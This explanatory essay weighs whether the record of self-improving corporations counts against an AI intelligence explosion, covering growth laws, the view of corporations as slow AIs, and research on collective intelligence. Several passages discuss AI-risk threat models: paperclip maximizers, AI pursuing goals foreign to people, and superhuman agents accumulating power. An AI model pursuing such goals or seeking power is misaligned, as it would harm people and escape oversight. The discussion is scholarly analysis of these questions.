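# Why Self-Improving Organizations Never Led to an Intelligence Explosion

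## What is the argument from organizations against an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a system's gains in ability make its next gains come faster, until the system far exceeds human ability. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design one better than itself, which could then design an even better one. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

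The step that Good's machine repeats is now called recursive self-improvement. A system uses its abilities to improve those abilities, then does so again with the improved ones. Current versions of the scenario begin with AI research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the trigger is an AI system that can run the whole cycle of AI development alone, from framing the research question to testing the new model. That system builds a better AI, which then builds an even better one.

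Organizations also try to improve their own abilities. An organization here is a group of people working together under shared rules, along with the computers and procedures they use. Firms, bureaucracies and research institutions all qualify. Because the computers count, an organization's abilities aren't limited to those of its members' brains. A firm can rent a warehouse full of processors and hire people to improve the software that runs on them. So organizations look like a rough, long-running trial of Good's idea.

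Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Organizations outperform any individual at many tasks.
2. Organizations invest in raising their own abilities. They hire, train and reorganise, and they buy better computers and write better software.
3. They have done this for a long time, with growing resources.
4. No organization has exploded.
5. So self-improvement by a system above human level does not, by itself, produce an intelligence explosion.

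This conclusion contradicts Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but AI might still cause one for some reason that has no parallel in firms. The stronger claim, that AI will not cause one, also requires the premise that AI systems will improve in much the same way as organizations have. That premise often goes unstated, and most of the disagreement is about it.

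### Who has made the argument

The software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam made this argument most bluntly in his 2014 essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which disputes the idea of a "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion that is over almost at once. Naam wrote that entities far more intelligent than humans are already working to augment themselves: "We call them corporations." Yet "not one has achieved transcendence". His favourite example is Intel, which designs its chips on computers that have become faster because of better chips.

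He had made the point more carefully in 2010, in a passage that Magnus Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. There Naam claimed only that superintelligence and the ability to improve oneself do not *always* lead to runaway growth, since negative feedback also comes into play. This is nearly the same as the numbered argument above. By 2014 he was calling the hard takeoff "almost certainly wrong", a stronger claim than the record of corporations can support.

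Some of that support comes from a calculation, which assumes that designing an intelligence gets harder with the square of the intelligence sought, just as the fastest approximate methods in computational chemistry slow down with the square of the system's size. Naam estimates that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage a further 19%, and the series would top out at twice the first AI's intelligence. An earlier version of the post, which Gwern quotes, used the same premise but concluded that the AI's first design would be only 70% as intelligent as the AI. The results differ because the earlier version multiplies the human team's intelligence by the square root of two (about 1.41), while the later one multiplies the AI's. I would not rely on either result, because the square is an analogy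 from chemistry and isn't based on Intel's history.

Vinding extends the argument from the firm to the economy. Even the largest technology company is a small part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest of it. He argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly began working on better software, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottleneck. Whether intelligence can explode then depends on whether the economy as a whole can grow explosively.

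François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, started from civilization as a whole. His 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" claimed that self-improving systems surround us and tend to improve linearly or along an S-shaped curve, because when one part gets better, other parts become bottlenecks. He considered science the closest match for a self-improving AI and judged its progress to be linear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the main proponents of the explosion thesis, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that a graph of world GDP refutes the general claim. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, and blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot".

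The economist Robin Hanson has raised a related doubt for longer than any of them. In an online debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, he described an imaginary company whose tools improve its own tools. By 2019, when AI Impacts recorded its *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he was arguing from innovation in general. He said that most innovation consists of many small gains with an occasional larger one, and that the best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly over time. He expected AI to progress the same way. He gave a sudden, concentrated takeoff some chance, but a lower one than Yudkowsky did.

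### The growth law

All of this needs a way to tell growing from exploding. A January 2018 post from Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, offers a homely example: a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, and nobody who owns one experiences a "wealth explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the equation that economists and AI forecasters commonly use to separate the cases. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) the symbol for ability is A; with I in its place the equation reads:

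dI/dt = k × I^r

The left side is the rate at which ability is rising. The constant k sets the overall speed, and the returns exponent, r, sets how much that rate increases with ability. Doubling ability multiplies the rate by 2^r, which is about 1.4 for r = 0.5, 2 for r = 1 and about 2.8 for r = 1.5.

If ability starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, every system initially improves at 10% a year. Ability after t years is then (1 + 0.05t)² for r = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for r = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for r = 1.5.

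| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The three systems are hard to tell apart for the first few years, and at year 5 they stand at about 1.6, 1.6 and 1.8. They separate later because their doubling times differ. With r = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second takes 11.7. With r = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. With r = 1.5, the first three doublings take 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 years, and the infinite series of doublings takes twenty years in total.

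*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that people who use models that reach infinity at a finite date generally expect them to stop matching reality before then, and that such a model can still be good if it first fits across a large range of ability. The power law is also only one possible rule. Under dI/dt = I × log(I), a system that starts above 1 grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

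For premise 4, the absence of an explosion so far is weaker evidence than it seems, because r could be above 1 and k very small. With r = 1.5 and k = 0.001 a year, the curve shoots upward only after two thousand years. It is much better evidence if percentage growth falls as an organization gets larger, since a system with r above 1 should grow by larger percentages as it gets bigger. Naam made this point in the 2010 passage, where he said that Google's revenue, staff and servers were all growing by smaller percentages as the company got bigger, and that the same was true of Intel and most other technology companies of a reasonable size.

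However, r depends on what we measure. Princeton CITP uses computer chess to argue for low returns, since chess programs' ratings rose almost linearly for over thirty years while computing capacity rose exponentially. If designing machines is similar, so that dI/dt follows the logarithm of I, then intelligence grows barely faster than linearly. But each equal increase in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. The choice of scale is even less settled for organizations, because revenue, headcount and patents are all proxies for ability and may give different values of r.

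Premise 4 is strongest for single firms and much weaker for humanity as a whole. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that, over the last million years, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. A growth rate proportional to size means r = 2, which is well within the explosive range, though population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

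### When the precedent carries over

Even if the record shows that r is below 1 for organizations, that is evidence about r for AI only if AI and organizations improve in the same way, and there is a specific reason to think they might not.

In a standard model of research, due to the economist Charles Jones, the pace of progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ and the existing stock of technology raised to the power 1 − β. λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed staff, r is 1 − β, and progress is slower than exponential. If the researchers are AI systems and the technology is their own efficiency, each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research, so the workforce grows along with the technology. *The Dynamics of Intelligence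 Explosions* shows that r then becomes 1 + λ − β.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, then r is 0.6 for the fixed human staff, whose progress slows down, and 1.2 for the AI workforce, whose progress explodes. Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, and duplication is equally wasteful. Two people could therefore agree about how hard research is and still disagree about whether an explosion will happen.

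A real firm that improves can spend its extra earnings on more people, so its staff is not fixed. If firms could turn money into capable colleagues as easily as efficiency gains turn into extra AI labour, a firm's r could also exceed 1. The evidence of slowing growth suggests that something hinders this, and the precedent's value as evidence about AI depends on what the obstacle is.

### Two kinds of reply

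Some defenders of the explosion reply that organizations are the wrong kind of intelligence. A shipping line may be better than any person at moving containers but very bad at composing music, whereas the AI in Good's scenario is better than people at everything. But the shipping line can hire a composer. A subtler version of the defenders' reply draws on *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018), which distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things like technological artifacts. By this distinction, a firm that buys better software increases its techne but not the intelligence of its members.

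Definitions alone cannot settle the question, though, because Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses the word "agency" specifically to include well-coordinated groups of agents. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, he says it matters little whether we picture a hundred agents or one, as long as the whole behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way. Whether actual firms are coherent or general enough is therefore a factual question.

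Other defenders accept organizations as a fair comparison but say that they were held back by particular limits that AI would not share. Yudkowsky's example is that every new human has to start learning from scratch, because nobody can copy and paste knowledge from one brain to another. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, also relied mainly on copying in his answer to Naam. He guessed that there are perhaps hundreds or low thousands of very strong human chess players, and pointed out that millions of computers can run the best chess program. He agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff. If the first AI needed 10,000 computers and wanted to try 1,000 improvements on itself, at twelve hours each for training and testing, one round would take 1.4 years. He expected a slower but still alarming change, in which cheaper hardware would turn one such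 AI into a whole civilization of them within twenty years or so, all thinking faster than people.

Speed is another limit that AI might escape. Writing for MIRI, Yudkowsky compared the feedback in a self-improving AI to the cascade of neutrons in a nuclear weapon, an ordinary positive feedback loop that runs extremely fast. In the growth law, a faster loop means a larger k but doesn't change r. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but raising k from 0.1 to 10 a year still makes ability grow about ten-thousandfold in twenty years instead of fourfold. So even if AI shares the low returns of organizations, as a critic might argue, that critic could still badly underestimate how much it will change in two decades.

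Those who reply that particular limits slowed organizations down also have to say which limits did so, and show that AI workers would be free of them. If Vinding is right that the limits lie outside the firm, in hardware and energy, then copying the workers would not remove them.

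## Is a corporation a slow kind of artificial intelligence?

The more closely organizations resemble AI, the more we can learn about AI from their record. Several writers think a corporation already is a slow artificial intelligence.

The science fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) gave this view its best-known form in a keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Leipzig. He called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let anyone register a company for a fee. Corporations are artificial and have goals, the law treats them as persons, and they can replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells. People who worry about AI often imagine a "paperclip maximizer", a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because it has no other aim. Stross argued that firms are similar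 because, whatever they make, they have to bring in revenue or they will go bust or be taken over by a bigger firm.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a clever machine couldn't step back and ask whether its current course was a good idea, as most adults have done. Then he decided that machines like this already surround us and "we just call them corporations". He granted that the people who run corporations are presumably capable of such insight, but said that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

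In *Emergences*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis (2019) counted nation states as well as corporations among the "early intelligences". He said their goals no longer match those of their founders, owners, employees or customers, and explained this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls, and no individual has as many as a giant corporation. Hillis also described a feedback loop in which corporations gather resources and invest in computing and AI, which presumably makes them richer and more capable. He thought this "runaway situation" might already have begun.

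The political theorist David Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, went further back. He argued that modern states and corporations are like robots because they can work regardless of the people and places involved, so the same blueprint has succeeded in both Denmark and South Korea. He used the name "the First Singularity" for the transformation they helped bring about, in which economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation and life expectancy more than doubled. If he is right, something like an explosion has already happened, but across whole societies as these forms of organization spread. That fits the long-run population figures in the previous section and is compatible with no single firm or state having pulled far ahead of the rest.

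### Two claims and several lessons

The analogy combines the claim that corporations have superhuman abilities with the claim that they pursue goals foreign to the people in them. Either could be true without the other. A relief charity may achieve far more than any of its donors could while doing just what they want. A bad committee may adopt a plan that none of its members likes and carry it out less competently than any of them would have alone. The argument against an intelligence explosion relies mainly on the claim about abilities. Goals matter to it only because they affect how hard an organization tries to improve itself.

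People who accept both claims can still disagree about whether to worry. Hillis wanted us to work out how to control corporations before we design rules for hypothetical robots. The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied in the same discussion that people became healthier and safer, on average, as these superhuman agents arose, so their goals need not conflict with ours. Hillis answered that this depends on the balance of power, which technology may be shifting towards corporations.

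Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, made a more formal case for reassurance by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument that superhuman AI would be disastrous. In this version, corporations pursue goals that differ from human ones, and their greater abilities should let them accumulate power, so the future should be very bad. Yet hardly anyone considers corporations an existential threat. One could reply that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough to destroy the world, or that the humans inside can rein them in. Grace answers that the argument about AI should then include these differences and show that they are real.

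Scott Alexander objected to using the analogy as evidence. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he agreed that corporations and future AIs are both "non-human optimizers" and will therefore be alike in some ways. He noted that Facebook consists entirely of people who know the value of offline friendships, but has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He thought Chiang was wrong to treat the likeness as a reason to dismiss fears of AI, which is like arguing that because stars resemble fusion power plants, there will never be any fusion power plants. This is a good objection to Chiang, who did write that the fears don't reflect a real threat. It is weaker against the argument from organizations, because physicists can learn a lot about fusion by studying stars. The comparison is informative wherever the same mechanism is at work, so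 we have to examine how corporations and AIs each work.

### Superhuman in what way?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present mind or group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better.

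Corporations resemble collective superintelligence more than the other kinds, according to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, though Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful than any existing group. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because these jobs can be divided into pieces small enough for one person to do.

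Corporations are not fast in Bostrom's sense. Engineers distinguish throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to complete one piece. A firm of ten thousand people has high throughput, but each step still takes as long as a person needs for it, and a decision that must pass through five offices takes longer than it would take one person. No number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. Slow steps lower k in the growth law, but they lower r only if they get slower as the firm grows.

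Quality is the hardest of the three to judge. AISafety.info guesses that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity. Some arithmetic shows why adding people might help so little. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a group always adopts the best idea any member has. The best idea will average about 138 in a group of a hundred, 149 in a group of a thousand and 158 in a group of ten thousand. Each tenfold increase in group size improves the best idea by less than the one before.

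Colleagues tend to have similar ideas, and a group benefits from its best idea only if it recognises it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional commentator at first took for a mistake, and it went on to win the game. If a junior member of a Go-playing firm had suggested that move, the senior players would probably have rejected it.

However, the calculation assumes that people work in parallel and never build on each other's ideas. A reader of the AISafety.info article objected that a sufficiently clever organization of ordinary minds might emulate a greater one. The objection has some merit, since even Einstein used geometry that Bernhard Riemann had worked out decades earlier. But it took generations of mathematicians and physicists to develop what Einstein needed, and no firm organized their work.

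### Muehlhauser and Benthall

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in the early 2010s, gave two reasons for not counting organizations as superintelligences. First, he defined superhuman intelligence as being at least as good as people at just about every skill they use to achieve their goals, including mathematics, music and social manipulation. An organization may be excellent at drilling oil wells, but one that beat even the median human at everything would be unusual. Second, organizations consist of people, who are not especially rational and whose brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

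Sebastian Benthall answered both objections in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*. He argued that we should judge an entity only by the skills relevant to its goals, so an oil company's lack of musical talent doesn't matter. He also counted an organization's computers, which may fill warehouses, as part of the organization, so its capacity isn't limited to the brains that fit in human skulls.

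Benthall's answer about breadth is too loose, because it would also count a chess program as broadly intelligent, since the program's only purpose is chess. The previous section's example of a shipping line that hires a composer is a better answer. But the company's music will be only as good as that composer can write, so hiring broadens a firm's abilities without raising them above those of the best people available. Muehlhauser's ceiling therefore still holds, at least for work that a firm cannot divide up or hand to a machine. Benthall's warehouses do raise the ceiling wherever software does the thinking. But the more of its thinking a firm leaves to software, the less we can learn about AI from its record that we couldn't learn from the software itself.

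Yudkowsky's essay "Corporations vs. superintelligences" explicitly argues that a corporation's advantage over its individual members depends on the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because the work can be divided among many people. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up Go in 2010, before programs could beat the best players, it would have played little better than the strongest player it could find. He thought corporate strategy was more like Go than like aircraft design, and that corporations are often worse at strategy than their own chief executives. Alexander took a similar view in an earlier post, "Things That Are Not Superintelligences".

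### Kasparov against the World

The usual illustration is a chess game from 1999. Garry Kasparov, the top-rated player in the world, played White over the internet against a team called the World, which anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part. Four young players recommended moves, and participants argued about them on an online forum. The team had a day to vote on each reply and played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

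The World had a day for every move, so latency doesn't explain its defeat. It had thousands of people to check variations, the part of chess that is easiest to divide, and it still lost to a single player. But it came much closer to winning than a typical voter would have, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. A majority of amateurs choosing among suggestions is also a poor model of a firm, which would have put its best player in charge and had the others work on analysis. In 2025 another crowd, of more than 140,000 people, held Magnus Carlsen to a draw. Two games can't establish the limit of a group's ability, but they suggest that tens of thousands of extra minds may bring a group only about level with the best individual when the problem is a single chain of decisions.

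How much this matters for self-improvement depends on whether improving an organization is more like designing an airliner or playing chess. Research has elements of both, since a laboratory can run a thousand experiments at once but someone has to decide which ones are worth running.

### Do corporations have goals of their own?

It may sound mystical to say that a group has a view its members lack. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Group Agency* (2011) how it can happen through ordinary voting. For them, a group is an agent if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them with reasonable consistency. Suppose three directors agree that they should build a factory only if demand will rise and a new process will work:

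| | Will demand rise? | Will the process work? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board, voting by majority, accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. To be consistent, the board has to override one of its own votes. For example, it might stand by its votes on demand and the process, and so build a factory that two of its three directors oppose.

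So a group's decisions can depart from what most of its members want, but that doesn't mean the group has one fixed aim, as the paperclip maximizer does. *The UFAI among us*, a post whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", argues for such an aim using an imaginary Apple employee, Joe, who wants more money for himself. If Joe could set the company's goal, Apple would give its money to him, but it tries to make money for Apple instead. The post infers that the company has acquired a goal like Joe's, with itself as the beneficiary. Readers traced the company's goal back to particular people. They replied that making money for Apple is an indirect way of making it for Apple's shareholders, and that executive pay suggests some employees do manage to set the company's goal to benefit themselves.

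Much of organization theory also counts against the idea that a firm pursues a single goal. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that decision-makers lack the time and information to find the best option, so they take the first one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Richard Cyert and James March built on the idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which describes a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers. Their goals often conflict. The sales department, for instance, wants plenty of stock, while the accountants want less. A firm rarely settles such conflicts for good. Instead, it attends to one goal and then another, and in good years it reduces conflict by paying members of the coalition more than it needs to. Even Stross conceded that existing corporations have "multiple agendas", including the desires of whoever is currently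 in charge.

This weakens the second premise of the argument from organizations, that organizations invest in raising their own abilities. They do, but a firm that has hit its profit target may spend the surplus on bonuses, so we never see what would happen if it put everything it could into improving. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that an AI would try harder, but that isn't certain. Grace points out that no real system can always choose the best action by a single measure, because doing so is computationally intractable. Grace adds that customers may prefer AI systems that keep to a role, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

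### Firms and bureaucracies

Yudkowsky complained in the discussion under *The UFAI among us* that people who call corporations superintelligences rarely extend the idea to governments and religions. One reader answered that corporations are legal persons and governments are not, but legal status has little to do with how either thinks or acts.

In its daily work, a bureaucracy such as a tax office is more machine-like than most firms. It applies written rules to files, and ideally it doesn't matter which clerk handles a case. At Hillis's talk, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that the East India Company had schools teach uniform handwriting and arithmetic so that one clerk could substitute for another. Hillis noted that where software now contains the policy, employees can't bend it even out of kindness. Grace imagines an AI that works this way, from a huge number of "if X then Y"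 rules. It might tidy a house reliably for years without looking for a better way to do it or trying to improve itself.

A bureaucracy is less like a maximizer. It has no equivalent of revenue, and its legislature usually gives it several conflicting duties. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that bureaucrats try to maximize their budgets, which would give a bureaucracy a single goal. But a tax office that becomes twice as efficient doesn't keep the savings, and may have its budget cut.

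Whole governments are different because they can tax the growth they help create. They also make their own laws, which is why Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* considers a superintelligent government much more hazardous than a superintelligent company. But the profitable firm is the closest match for self-improvement, because it can spend what it gains from one improvement on the next. A tax office that has barely changed in fifty years is therefore poor evidence against an intelligence explosion compared with a firm that has reinvested its profits for fifty years and still slowed down.

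## Do groups become more intelligent as they grow?

A firm that reinvests its profits usually spends part of them on more staff. Extra people can do more work, but it matters for the argument from organizations whether they also make the firm more intelligent. Psychologists have tried to measure a group's intelligence much as they measure a person's.

### The c factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence or g. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies, with 699 people in total, that looked for the same pattern in groups. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and joint moral judgments, then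 played checkers against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a broader set of tasks, then finished with a design problem that required building a house, garage and pool from limited materials.

To extract the factor, the researchers measured how strongly groups' scores on different tasks correlated. In the first study, the average correlation between any two of the five tasks was 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis then finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variance between groups. If five tasks all correlate at 0.28, that combination accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or about 42% of the variance. Woolley and colleagues reported 43% in the first study and 44% in the second, while tests of individuals typically give 30–50%. They named the factor c, for collective intelligence. Some of that 43% would appear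 even if the tasks were unrelated, since five unrelated tasks would give 20%.

A group's c predicted its performance at checkers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52. Surprisingly, across both studies c correlated at only 0.15 with the average intelligence of the group's members and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It correlated at 0.26 with their average social sensitivity, measured by a test in which people judge someone's state of mind from a photograph of their eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.41 between c and the variance in speaking turns, though only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded speaking turns. Groups with more women also did better, mostly because women scored higher on the eyes test.

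If these results are right, an organization has an easy way to improve itself. Woolley and colleagues thought it should be much easier to raise a group's intelligence than a person's, perhaps with better tools for working together.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) later pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, c, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the test. The best predictor of c was how a group collaborated, followed by its members' skill and then its composition. According to Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Collective intelligence can be predicted and quantified, new study finds* (2021), collaboration was about twice as important as skill. Woolley was a co-author of the study, so it was not an independent check.

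### What the critics found

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, doubted that the data show a single factor. They reanalysed six samples and concluded that no general factor explains much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. The 43% figure can overstate the factor's influence because it includes variation that belongs to single tasks. A stricter measure is the average share of a task's variance that the factor explains. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, calculated this as 30% across eight samples, far below the 50% that some statisticians recommend. But Rowe also got 30% from an ordinary IQ test given to 85 individuals, so anyone who rejects c on this ground would have to doubt g as well.

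Bates and Gupta (2016) raised a different objection in *Smart groups of smart people*. They did find a strong common factor in their groups, but thought it was just the members' own intelligence. Across three new studies with 312 people, they attributed around 80% of the differences in group performance to individual IQ. This is hard to reconcile with the 2010 paper's correlation of 0.15, which would correspond to about 2% of the variance.

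Part of the disagreement is between research teams. Rowe and colleagues found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the c factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. The correlation between c and members' average IQ was 0.32 in the independent studies and 0.10 in those by Woolley's team. When Rowe and colleagues pooled the studies that gave groups a further task after the test, performance on that task correlated 0.26 with c and only 0.06 with average IQ. This is weak evidence that c is the better predictor, because the IQ figure comes from just five samples and earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put it at 0.28.

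The later data show that groups which do well on one short laboratory task tend to do well on others. Of the 171 correlations between tasks that Rowe and colleagues collected, 163 were positive. It is still unclear how much of this comes from the members' own ability. The social explanation is uncertain too, because the eyes test may be poor at telling people apart. Scores on it often bunch near the maximum, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. *High-performing teams* describes a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logical puzzles. They needed several factors for planning, conflict and creative work, which take up much of a manager's week. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) have since reanalysed the pooled data and now favour a hierarchy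 with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

Even if c is real, it doesn't show that larger groups are more intelligent. It ranks groups against one another, and the groups in the review by Rowe and colleagues had between two and six members. *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* gives a direct comparison for 176 groups averaging three or four people. A group's rationality score had a correlation of 0.71 with its members' average score and 0.11 with its size, the latter too weak to distinguish from zero.

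### When a vote beats a person

The best theoretical case for larger groups is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them right. Suppose also that each member has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that one member's mistakes don't make another's more likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

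With three members who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which makes about 65% in total. The same calculation for larger groups gives the second column of this table:

| Members | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, with shared errors | Independent, each right 40% of the time |
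|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 2% |

The improvement from 60% to 98% depends heavily on members making their errors independently. For the third column, suppose that the evidence is misleading on one question in five, and that members are right 20% of the time on those questions and 70% of the time on the rest. Each member's overall accuracy is still 60%. A group of eleven does almost as well as it would if its members' errors were independent. But a large group gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong, because everyone sees the same bad evidence, so its accuracy can never exceed 80%.

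Averaging people's estimates of a number has a similar limit. If the errors of any two people correlate at 0.2, the average of n people's estimates is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + 0.2(n − 1)) independent estimates. For 101 people, that is fewer than five, and adding more people never raises it above five. People in a firm have often had the same training, passed the same interviews and read the same reports, so their errors probably correlate too. Hiring someone with a different background may then improve the firm's estimates more than hiring ten more people like those already there.

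The last column shows the theorem in reverse. If members are right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member, and a large group is almost certain to be wrong. This might happen on a technical question where a misconception is common.

### Process loss

Voting requires very little of participants. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* distinguishes this pooling of separate judgments from the work of groups whose members interact. Organizations do most of their work through interaction, which lets people build on each other's ideas but also has drawbacks.

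In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process losses. Potential productivity is what the members could achieve if they used their abilities perfectly. Process losses come from poor coordination, such as two people doing the same job, and from lower motivation.

The oldest evidence for such losses comes from Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who measured how hard people pulled on a rope. *Matching or Crashing?* (2015) describes the Ringelmann effect as an inverse relation between group size and individual performance. In the figures usually quoted from his experiments, each member of a team of eight pulled about half as hard as a person pulling alone, so the team was still about four times as strong as one person. The psychologist Alan Ingham and his colleagues later repeated the experiment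 with blindfolded people who wrongly believed that others were pulling behind them. These people had nobody in their way but still pulled less hard than when they believed they were alone, so motivation must explain part of the effect.

Losses of this kind can eventually make a larger group produce less in total. Suppose each person loses 2% of their working time for every colleague they have to keep up with. A group of n people then produces n × (1 − 0.02(n − 1)) times as much as one person. Ten people do the work of 8.2, and twenty-five do the work of 13. After twenty-six the total falls, and forty people do the work of only 8.8. Real organizations avoid much of this loss by dividing into teams, so that most employees never have to deal with each other, although the managers who connect the teams cost money too.

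Steiner also saw that a group's potential depends on how the task combines its members' efforts. Pulling a rope is additive, because the forces add up. Solving a riddle is disjunctive, because only one member has to solve it. The previous section's calculation about the best idea in a group of ten thousand was for a disjunctive task, and the gains kept shrinking. In a conjunctive task, everyone has to succeed. Climbers roped together, for example, can go no faster than the slowest. If each of a hundred people does their part correctly 99% of the time, the whole job goes right only 37% of the time. Each person added to such a task makes success less likely, unless someone checks the work.

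### Experiments with small groups

A group of five will usually beat the average person simply because its best member is likely to be better than average. To find out whether working together adds anything, researchers compare the group with the best of the same number of people working alone. *Collaborative Problem Solving in Mixed Reality* (2024) reviews the literature and concludes that interacting groups generally fall short of equally large pools of individuals, with little evidence of exceptions.

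One exception is the code-breaking puzzle in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin et al., 2006). Individuals and groups of two to five had to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. On each trial they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, then guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was correct. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. They also proposed more complex equations, which can reveal more of the code at once. Pairs did no better than two people working separately, according to Scientific American, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) likewise found that trios beat both pairs and the best individuals on arithmetic puzzles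 with letters in place of digits.

These puzzles suit groups because a member who finds the answer can prove it to the rest, and members can show each other their mistakes. Three people may be enough to catch most mistakes. On tasks without a provable answer, working in a group can hurt. Mempowered, a website about memory research, reports that people who brainstorm together produce fewer ideas than the same people do alone, probably because hearing other people's ideas interrupts their own train of thought.

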